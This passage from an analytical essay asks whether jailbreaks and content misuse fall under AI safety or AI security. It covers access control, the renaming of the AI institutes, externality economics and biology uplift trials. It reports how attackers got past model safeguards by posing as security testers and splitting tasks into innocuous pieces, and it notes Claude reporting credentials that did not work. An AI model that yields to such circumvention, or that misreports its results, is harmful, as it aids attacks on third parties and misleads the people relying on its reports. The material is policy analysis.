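The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because refusal training is an unusual kind of access control. Shirey credits James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force with introducing the reference monitor, the part of a system that controls access to resources. Anderson wanted it to check every access attempt, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. A model's tendency to refuse falls well short of this standard, since it is part of the same unverifiable network that processes the attacker's input.

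A more serious difficulty is that a chatbot has no internal list of what is permitted. In an ordinary access control system, if a fault lets the wrong person open a file, the owner can check the list of people who were allowed to open it. When a chatbot answers a borderline question, nothing in the model shows whether the owner would have approved the answer or the restriction failed. Somebody has to consult the written rules, which may not cover the question. The authorisation reading therefore depends on an outside statement of what is allowed, as the integrity reading depended on the set S of permitted outputs.

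If written rules define what users are authorised to do, a user who asks for weapons instructions in plain words and gets them has also exceeded their permission. Shirey defines an attack as an intentional act that tries to evade security services and violate a system's security policy. By that definition, the plain request doesn't seem to be an attack, because the user evaded nothing, but a jailbreak is one if refusal training counts as a security service. NIST drew almost the same distinction in 2025.

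However, Shirey classifies inside attacks by where the attacker starts, not by what the attack damages. An employee who sells customer records attacks confidentiality and one who falsifies the accounts attacks integrity, but both are inside attacks. Calling a jailbreaker an insider therefore doesn't identify what has been lost. It could be control of the service, but that description also covers very different attacks. MITRE cites a report of attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to access AI models. Someone who does this makes unauthorised use of the service even if they request only permitted content. Better password protection would help against that attacker, but not against a jailbreaker who logs in with their own password.

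## Whether content misuse belongs to AI safety or to AI security

Researchers don't agree on the boundary between AI safety and AI security. Some divide the fields by whether anyone meant to cause harm, and others by what needs protection. Governments add to the confusion by using "security" to mean national security. An agreed boundary could make a fourth attacker goal unnecessary. Perhaps a jailbreak does the service's owner little harm, and what matters is the harm people do with the output. Security specialists could then keep their three attacker goals and leave forbidden content to AI safety.

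### Accidents and attacks

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience to intentional attacks.

Their example comes from communications. Alice sends Bob a message m, and noise on the line may corrupt it. She therefore adds a checksum, a short number S = CRC(m) computed from the message. Bob computes the checksum of the message m′ that reaches him, and if CRC(m′) ≠ S, he knows that something went wrong. This doesn't work against Eve, who changes the message on purpose, because she can compute a new checksum to match. To let Bob detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code MAC(m, k) that also depends on a secret key k, which only she and Bob have. In this analogy, safety means protecting against accidental errors such as noise, while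 security means protecting against deliberate attackers such as Eve.

Under this definition, a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data has a safety problem, and one that an attacker manipulates into writing malicious code has a security problem. The weapons and abusive-text cases belong to security, but so do the spam and hidden-instruction cases, since all four involve an attacker. The definition separates attacks from accidents well enough, but it doesn't distinguish one attack from another.

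The same text can fall under safety or security, depending on what caused the chatbot to produce it. Lin and colleagues list avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and defending against jailbreaks under security. A dangerous procedure is therefore a safety failure if the chatbot volunteers it to a student who asked an ordinary question, and a security failure if a jailbreaker extracts it. The distinction is reasonable because the cause affects how to prevent the next failure, just as preventing another house fire depends on whether the last one was caused by bad wiring or arson.

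Users with mixed intentions are harder to classify. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that casual users sometimes try adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for fun. These users mean to get past the restriction but not to hurt anyone. Lin and colleagues would probably still call this an attack, because their adversaries include people with "unauthorized objectives". If a missing refusal is a vulnerability, they would presumably also call it an attack when someone who wants a weapon asks for instructions in plain words. Their idea of a security problem would then be broader than NIST's misuse enablement, which requires the user to get around a restriction.

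A more serious difficulty comes from the second half of Lin and colleagues' definition of security, under which a secure system preserves its "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" when someone attacks it. They don't identify which of the three a jailbreak violates. Integrity is the most likely, because their list of assets includes the critical functions an AI performs, and refusing weapons requests may be one of those. But this repeats the view that jailbreaks are integrity violations. If a jailbreak violates none of the three, it is a security matter only under the first half of the definition. Either way, assigning jailbreaks to security doesn't settle whether the triad needs a fourth entry.

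The story of Alice, Bob and Eve has a similar gap, because it assumes that Alice and Bob both want the message to arrive intact and that the adversary, Eve, is an outsider. In the weapons case, the adversary is Bob, who receives the message exactly as the chatbot sent it, so a secret key would not prevent the misuse.

### Protecting the system and protecting everyone else

According to Qi and colleagues, safety typically means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, while security typically means protecting the system from malicious outsiders. They add that safety researchers have mostly studied accidents and security researchers have mostly studied attackers.

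In older industries, these two distinctions tend to coincide. At a nuclear plant, a safety engineer worries about an accident that releases radiation, and a security officer worries about intruders. Governments negotiated over nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and each developed its own laws and arrangements for sharing information, though the International Atomic Energy Agency has recently suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more. With a jailbreak, the two distinctions conflict. The attack is deliberate, which suggests security, but the worst harm is outside the system, which suggests safety.

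The 2025 International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts, puts malicious use under safety. As Lin and colleagues quote it, safety includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", while security means resilience to "technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of the underlying model's source code". The weapons case is clearly a nefarious use. It may also be technical interference, since the user attacks a protective measure, and the definitions allow a case to be both. But the report's examples of interference are cyberattacks and leaks, which suggests that the definition of security was not written with typed questions in mind.

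According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2026 edition keeps misuse as one of three categories of risk, beside malfunctions and systemic risks, and its examples of misuse include extortion, cyberattacks and intimate images made without consent. Although the report is named for safety, the UK AI Security Institute helps to produce it by housing its secretariat, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report.

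Qi and colleagues describe a causal chain that involves both fields. An attacker first defeats some property of the system, which is a security failure, and the system's behaviour then harms people or things around it, which is a safety matter. The definitions imply the following results for the four test cases.

| | By intent (Lin and colleagues) | By use or interference (the 2025 safety report) | By stage (Qi and colleagues) |
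|---|---|---|---|
| Spam case | Security | Probably security | Security failure, then a minor harm to the mailbox owner |
| Weapons case | Security | Safety | Security failure, then possibly a grave harm to others |
| Abusive-text case | Security | Safety | Security failure, then harm to the target |
| Hidden-instruction case | Security | Probably security | Security failure, then harm to the user |

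Thinking in stages helps clarify an early argument about jailbreaking. Critics argued that nobody was in danger because a jailbroken model's explanation of how to build a bomb was naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues replied that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, and that breaking it is a security failure even when little harm follows. They also expected the harm to grow as models became more capable, which was a reason to study guardrails early. They were right about the growth in harm, judging by the viable attack plans that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office obtained in 2026.

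It is harder to accept the claim that a broken guardrail matters whatever the harm, because it would apply even when a user gets a financial assistant to write a sonnet. Someone has to decide which guardrails deserve serious effort, and it is hard to see how they could do that without considering what happens outside the system if a guardrail fails.

### Average failures and worst failures

The two fields also measure failure differently, which makes it harder for security specialists to hand the problem over. Let S(x) again be the outputs a developer allows in response to an input x, and let D be the mix of requests that ordinary users send. Someone who studies accidents wants to know the average failure rate,

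average over x in D of Pr[M(x) ∉ S(x)],

while someone who studies attackers wants to know the worst case,

maximum over all x of Pr[M(x) ∉ S(x)].

Qi and colleagues observe that an attacker who knows about a fault may be able to trigger it every time, even if other people trigger it by accident only once in a million times. Past records are a fairly good guide to the average rate of accidents but a poor guide to what attackers will try next, because attackers change their methods.

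Refusal training can therefore succeed at reducing the harmful answers that ordinary users come across and still fail to stop a determined attacker from getting them. Qi and colleagues think that people who dismiss such training because of jailbreaks have confused these two tests.

If safety researchers took over the weapons case, they would therefore still need to consider the worst input an attacker could find. The maximum also treats every violation alike, so security researchers who kept the case would need to know which answers help someone build a weapon. For these reasons, Qi and colleagues want people who manage AI risks to use both fields' methods. They also warn that researchers may call for "AI safety" rules and mean to include attacks, while the officials who write the rules take "safety" to mean accidents and leave the attacks out.

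In practice, the worst case barely distinguishes one chatbot from another, because it is very bad for all of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers more than 30 models. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested, so they also measured how much effort an attack takes. For certain kinds of request, the effort experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40.

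### Context the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that for most misuse, even a better model couldn't tell which requests to refuse, because whether a request is harmful depends on facts the model doesn't have. Their argument applies under both ways of dividing the fields.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The email is ordinary, and the malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never receives. To refuse to write all phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Disinformation is much the same. They cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of the news and add the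 misleading context afterwards.

They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside models, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also favour reviewing all of a customer's past requests together, because a company can learn more from several hundred requests than from one.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat misuse as a safety question and count prompt injection as a different kind of safety failure. They object to the idea that anyone can answer safety questions by examining a model alone. That objection would apply equally if misuse belonged to security.

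They also set jailbreaks aside as "potentially fixable" and concentrate on misuse that requires no jailbreak. Their argument therefore shows that a lot of misuse would remain even if nobody could jailbreak a chatbot, but not that jailbreaks are harmless or that NIST was wrong to classify them. The experiments in which Glukhov and colleagues split forbidden questions into innocent ones suggest that people could still get dangerous knowledge from such a chatbot.

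Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Cullen considers blanket statements that exclude either approach unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give this reply some support. They make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first made another exception for intimate images of people who hadn't consented, but a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether someone consented. They agreed, and added that many developers sensibly refuse all requests for nudes, whereas refusing all requests for emails would be hard to justify.

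This concession is probably the best argument for the reply. A model doesn't need to know the context if refusing in every context does little harm. That seems true of complete weapons instructions, since very few people have a good reason to ask a public chatbot for them. It isn't true of most individual questions about laboratory work. Abusive text is somewhere in between, because a chatbot can recognise an insult but can't tell whether a novelist or a stalker is asking for it.

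Newer evidence has weakened some of the essay's factual claims. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about creating pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts for a terrorist were practical steps such as growing cells without killing them. The UK AI Security Institute has since found that people without a scientific background who used both a leading model and the internet had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with using the internet alone. It also found that models were up to 90 per cent better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

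So models now also help with some of the hard parts. But most of that help is ordinary biology, which a chatbot can't refuse to discuss without becoming useless to honest biologists. The new evidence suggests the danger is greater, but it is still just as hard for a model to recognise.

### The British and American institutes change their names

In 2023, the UK government founded an AI Safety Institute. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted it to study all the risks of AI, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

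The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Its new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

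"Security" here means protecting the country and its citizens, which is very different from protecting an AI system from attackers. In Qi and colleagues' terms, most of the examples concern safety. The same government also supports a Laboratory for AI Security Research, and Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security* defines AI security for that laboratory as defending AI models and applications against adversaries. The weapons case easily fits the institute's idea of security, but it fits the laboratory's only if getting a forbidden answer from a model counts as harming the model.

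The new remit also separates two test cases that the definitions above keep together. Weapons instructions are a central concern, but abuse of a private person is one only if it amounts to a crime that the new team studies, even though the same jailbreak may produce both.

Critics thought the government was abandoning people whom AI was already harming. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Independent that a range of harms might go unaddressed, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the UK institute's partnership with defence scientists, arguing that weaknesses in leading models could themselves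 endanger national security.

Defenders saw more continuity. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes. He also kept risks from "the models themselves" within the institute's remit, alongside risks from criminals. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* argued that the name was not worth disputing as long as the equivalent American institute continued to study both misuse and faults in the systems. It compared studying misuse alone to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the aeroplane.

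The United States followed on 3 June 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That focus still covers misuse involving weapons but, as in Britain, largely excludes abusive text.

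Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a real change in priorities, away from long-term risks and public accountability and towards speed and competition with other countries. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie instead described the centre as continuing the institute's core mission, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. By November 2026, the centre had another name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same duties as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

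### What the institutes have done since

Both institutes still test safeguards against jailbreaks, and they usually call this work security. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* described how both had tested the filters the company uses to stop jailbreaks. It called the weaknesses they found "vulnerabilities", the usual word for flaws in software, and one of them led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards. The British institute described the work as improving "model security" in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

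NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against two kinds of attack and presented both kinds of failure as security shortcomings. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The evaluation measured the two failures separately, much as NIST's taxonomy gives them different attacker goals.

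The same evaluation also covered political content, so content was clearly still part of CAISI's work. The centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Lutnick had objected to censorship in June, and by September his department was assessing the political content of chatbots' answers. Perhaps the officials saw no inconsistency, since they were criticising a foreign government's influence rather than restricting Americans' speech.

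The British institute still uses the word "safety". Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an organisation dedicated to "AI safety and security research", and it covers emotional dependence on chatbots and their use in political research, which are not usually considered threats to national security. The institute organises some of its technical work by the source of the danger. It has advertised posts in a Safeguards Analysis team, which counters misuse, and in Control and Alignment teams, which try to prevent people from losing control of AI systems. This division is arguably more useful than the label "safety" or "security", because stopping jailbreakers requires different expertise from stopping a model that acts against instructions.

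The names have also been a poor guide to policy. In May 2026, the American centre, which still had "Innovation" in its name, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), and developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Such tests can show what a model could do for a weapons maker, but not how hard the safeguards would be for that person to get past.

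### Money, staff and accountability

Whether misuse is classed as safety or security matters when the label determines who gets paid. Qi and colleagues point out that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded such work separately. A researcher seeking funding to make refusals harder to bypass would probably have had to describe the problem as security. Developers face a similar choice when they decide which flaws outsiders can report for a bug bounty.

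In Britain, the clearest effects of the new remit were that work on bias moved elsewhere and a new team took up criminal misuse. People harmed by biased systems now have to look to other programmes. Little seems to have changed in the weapons case, because the institute was already testing safeguards.

The American centre's circumstances affect its work more than its choice of words does. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

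Critics of that arrangement fear that officials could alter or suppress findings because of political pressure or deference to the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. If the centre finds that a chatbot readily gives out weapons instructions, the public will learn of it only if someone publishes the result, whether staff file it under safety or security.

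## Who is harmed: the owner of the system or other people

If a chatbot gives out weapons instructions, the people in most danger may never have used it. But a threat model normally starts with an asset and its owner. Lin and colleagues list the model, its data, the computers it runs on, the intellectual property in it and the functions it performs as assets, and these normally belong to the developer or deployer. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy mentions outputs that could harm others, but only as an example of what an owner might choose to restrict.

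The four test cases look rather different once the people harmed have their own column.

| | Attacker | Asset | Asset owner | Person harmed | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam case | Spammer | The filter's accuracy | Mail provider or mailbox owner | Mailbox owner | Whoever runs the filter |
| Weapons case | User | The restriction on weapons instructions | Developer or deployer | People attacked with the weapon | Developer, deployer, sellers of materials, police |
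| Abusive-text case | User | The restriction on abuse | Developer or deployer | The target of the abuse | Developer, deployer, the service that delivers the message |
| Hidden-instruction case | Author of the hidden instruction | The assistant's reliability | Developer or deployer | The assistant's user | Developer, deployer and, to some extent, the user |

In the spam and hidden-instruction cases, the attack harms someone who relies on the system. Even if that person doesn't own it, they are usually a customer of the owner and can complain or go elsewhere. The attacks that produce weapons information or abusive text harm a third party who neither owns the system nor asked for the output. A third party has no account to cancel and no way to check how well the chatbot's safeguards work. In the two-player game that Barreno and colleagues described, the defender chooses whether to count a third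 party's losses.

### Hijacked computers and open mail relays

In economics, an externality is a side effect of a decision on people outside it. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river and has little reason to stop because most of the harm falls on people downstream. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore (2006) applied this kind of reasoning to computers and argued that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does.

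Moore and Anderson (2011), in *Economics and Internet Security*, give several examples of security failures that harm people other than the system's owner. Banks encourage customers to bank online to save money on branches, even though some of the resulting fraud costs the customers money. A power company that loses control of its equipment loses revenue, but a long blackout costs everyone else far more. Criminals who hijack a home computer typically use it to send spam or attack other machines, so its owner may hardly notice and has little reason to pay for better protection.

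Open mail relays are another old example. In the 1990s, many mail servers forwarded mail from anyone to anyone, and spammers used them to send junk mail in bulk. The server's owner lost some capacity, but most of the nuisance fell on the recipients. Other administrators began sharing lists of open relays and refusing their mail. Owners who left a relay open then risked having their own organisation's mail rejected, which gave them a much stronger reason to close it.

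Security specialists took harm to outsiders into account long before chatbots existed, without adding a fourth attacker goal. A hijacked computer runs software that its owner never approved, which is an integrity violation whatever the computer does next. The open relay is closer to a jailbreak, because the spammer uses a function the server offers without altering the server. But an open relay has no restriction to get around, so under the 2025 edition's definition, abusing it would count as misuse enablement only if the owner had closed it to strangers and a spammer had found a way back in.

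Harm to third parties is therefore a fairly weak reason to treat misuse as a separate category, but a much stronger reason not to base a system's level of protection on its owner's losses.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a chatbot has a 2 per cent chance each year of helping someone carry out a serious attack that they couldn't have managed otherwise. The attack would cost the developer $150 million in legal bills and lost customers, and it would cost third parties $5 billion. Multiplying each cost by the probability gives the expected losses:

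developer: 0.02 × $150 million = $3 million a year

third parties: 0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million a year

Suppose also that each $1 million a year spent on safeguards halves the remaining probability.

| Developer's yearly spending | Chance of an attack | Developer's expected loss | Third parties' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $3 million | $100 million |
| $1 million | 1% | $1.5 million | $50 million |
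| $2 million | 0.5% | $0.75 million | $25 million |
| $6 million | 0.03% | $0.05 million | $1.6 million |

The first $1 million spent saves the developer $1.5 million, so it is worth spending. The second would save only $0.75 million. A developer that considers only its own losses therefore stops at $1 million, which leaves third parties with an expected loss of $50 million a year.

If the developer counted everyone's losses, it would spend $6 million, because the sixth million would prevent about $1.6 million in total losses and a seventh would prevent only about $0.8 million. The extra $5 million would reduce third parties' losses by about $48 million.

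Moore and Anderson want the law to place liability on whoever can fix the problem. In this example, partial liability would be enough. The developer would buy the sixth million dollars' worth of safeguards once it had to pay for about $3.2 billion of the damage from an attack, because its own expected loss would then reach $64 million. The main difficulty in practice is that nobody knows the probability of an attack. In the weapons case, several parties could also prevent the harm, and a court would have to decide how much of it to attribute to the chatbot.

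### What a jailbreak can cost the owner

A defender of the traditional security model can reply that a jailbreak does harm the owner. Customers may lose confidence in the developer, victims may sue it over the bypassed safeguards, and a government may restrict the product. If the asset includes the developer's reputation and its freedom to sell the model, a jailbreak is an ordinary threat to that asset.

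The best evidence for this reply comes from June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

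The department's letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, but officials told Anthropic they had acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

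The bypass may not have been the only reason for the export controls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the way the company responded to the problems. Kahn also reports that some observers suspected the administration of punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. But a circumvented safeguard was at least the stated trigger, and the owner lost its newest products for almost three weeks. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing that month, and Kahn thought the order could put investors off.

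That is a serious loss to the owner, but it seems to have had little to do with harm to anyone else. Anthropic mentions no victim in its account. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the report down, but it named the other models, so the claim is fairly easy to check.

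The repair also shifted some of the burden to honest customers. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The table of test cases does not include these customers, who would face a small inconvenience every day from a safeguard that mainly protects other people.

Government action can make an owner spend more. In the invented example, suppose the risk of a recall added $40 million a year to the developer's expected loss, and safeguards reduced that risk at the same rate. The developer would then spend $5 million instead of $1 million, close to the $6 million that would be best for everyone. But it would spend the money to prevent embarrassing jailbreaks, which aren't always the dangerous ones. A jailbreak that a researcher publishes may do more damage to the developer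 than one that a criminal keeps secret.

Another problem with relying on the owner's losses is that the owner can reduce them without protecting anyone else. Moore and Anderson describe research by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang that separates protection, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, from self-insurance, which only reduces the insured person's loss when an attack succeeds. Protection often helps other people as well, but self-insurance doesn't. A developer worried about its reputation and legal bills can reduce its expected loss by buying insurance, hiring lawyers and writing terms of service that blame the user, none of which helps the target of the abuse.

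The older scheme of integrity, availability and privacy can therefore include jailbreaks, as its defenders claim. But the harm is then measured by the owner's loss, which was large in the Fable 5 case even though nobody else had evidently suffered.

### Misuse that reached other people

An espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 targeted other organisations rather than Anthropic, the owner of the system. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

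The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

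The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company then investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's own records, and the company could see only the part of the operation that went through Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in being seen to catch spies, although admitting that they got past the model's training reflects badly on its product.

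The triad describes the break-ins well if the asset is the victims' data, because stealing it violates their confidentiality. It describes what happened to Anthropic much less well, because Anthropic's account mentions no damage to its own systems. For cyberattacks, one could treat Claude as the attacker's tool and analyse only the break-in. That doesn't work for weapons or abuse, because the victims may have no computer system involved.

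Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and many of the people affected had no connection with Anthropic. One set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider and put it on a public website to press the provider to pay.

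The same criminals stole AI access keys from a target's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner was in much the same position as the owner of a hijacked home computer. The criminals misused its account, but other people suffered most of the damage.

In Mali, a subscriber who was probably a consultant to the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from the part that compiles a file on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the system kept working because it runs on local computers with other models. The table of test cases lists the developer among those who can prevent harm, but Anthropic could do so here only while the subscriber was still writing the software. It isn't clear that the subscriber had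 to get round any safeguard. If not, the work falls outside NIST's 2025 definition of misuse enablement, although it may have affected more people than any of the break-ins.

A group in northern Yemen came closer to using a model to build a weapon. It used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding the purpose and spreading the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. Its members already had expertise and hardware, unlike the lone amateur people tend to imagine.

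WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that the 2026 cases also included a request for help making a virus more harmful. A request is much weaker evidence of harm than a break-in or a rocket test. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers frauds closer to everyday life, such as romance scams and fake legal services, as well as covert political campaigns.

None of these reports can show how common such harm is. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. Anthropic's count of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 is broader, but it includes only people caught by the company's automated systems or investigators. A developer may also never learn that a user has sent a private person abusive text, because the message arrives on another service.

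### How much do models add?

The victims' losses count against a chatbot only to the extent that the attacker couldn't have caused them without it. Researchers call the capability it adds "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes uplift as a change in what people can do that is attributable to having access to AI. Anthropic tries to judge the uplift in its misuse cases from the speed, scale and depth of the attacks, but these judgments are informed guesses because there is no control group of similar criminals working without AI.

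Suppose N people attempt an attack, each with a chance q of succeeding by using the internet alone, and each success does harm H. If access to a model multiplies the chance of success by r, the expected harm that the model adds is

N · q · (r − 1) · H.

When r is 1, the model adds nothing, however alarming its answers are. The formula leaves out people who attempt an attack only because the model made it look possible, so its figure may be too low.

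*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on r in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured roughly how much a successful jailbreak would help someone.

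Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), though chance could explain the difference. Its members also tended to get further through the individual steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

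Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. If r in the formula is 1.42, the people who would have tried anyway would do 42 per cent more harm, but the range runs from 26 per cent less to 162 per cent more. The trial makes a fivefold effect unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't show that such an effect is unlikely with the much stronger models people have now.

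Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a far larger effect for work done on a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight task sets, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that experts had tried.

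The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the participants weren't getting the most out of the models. Despite the safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed. This suggests that many did not need a jailbreak, which weakens the case for blaming only the people who circumvent restrictions.

The two results are compatible. Answering a question about a laboratory procedure is much easier than carrying it out, and participants in the laboratory trial had trouble with both the manual work and the models' mistakes. In a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors recalls that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial tested how much this ability would help a beginner in the laboratory, and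 in mid-2025 it apparently did not help very much.

Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested planning instead. The researchers asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group used a model from the start, another used only public tools, and a third planned without the model one day and revised the plan with it the next. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group each came from. This design separates a model's help in making a new plan from its help in improving an existing one.

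The plans made with a model sometimes received expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. An answer can evidently be as good as an expert's and still add little to what a determined person could find by searching. The study took place before release, and the researchers used the results to choose safeguards, so it doesn't measure how much the released product would help an attacker. Amazon was also testing its own technology, though the blind grading makes that less of a worry.

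Even a good estimate of uplift doesn't directly give an estimate of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the laboratory trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One possible reason is that novices account for only part of the risk. If the fivefold increase applied only to the risk from novices, a doubling of the total would mean that novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk.

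### What the attacker could get elsewhere

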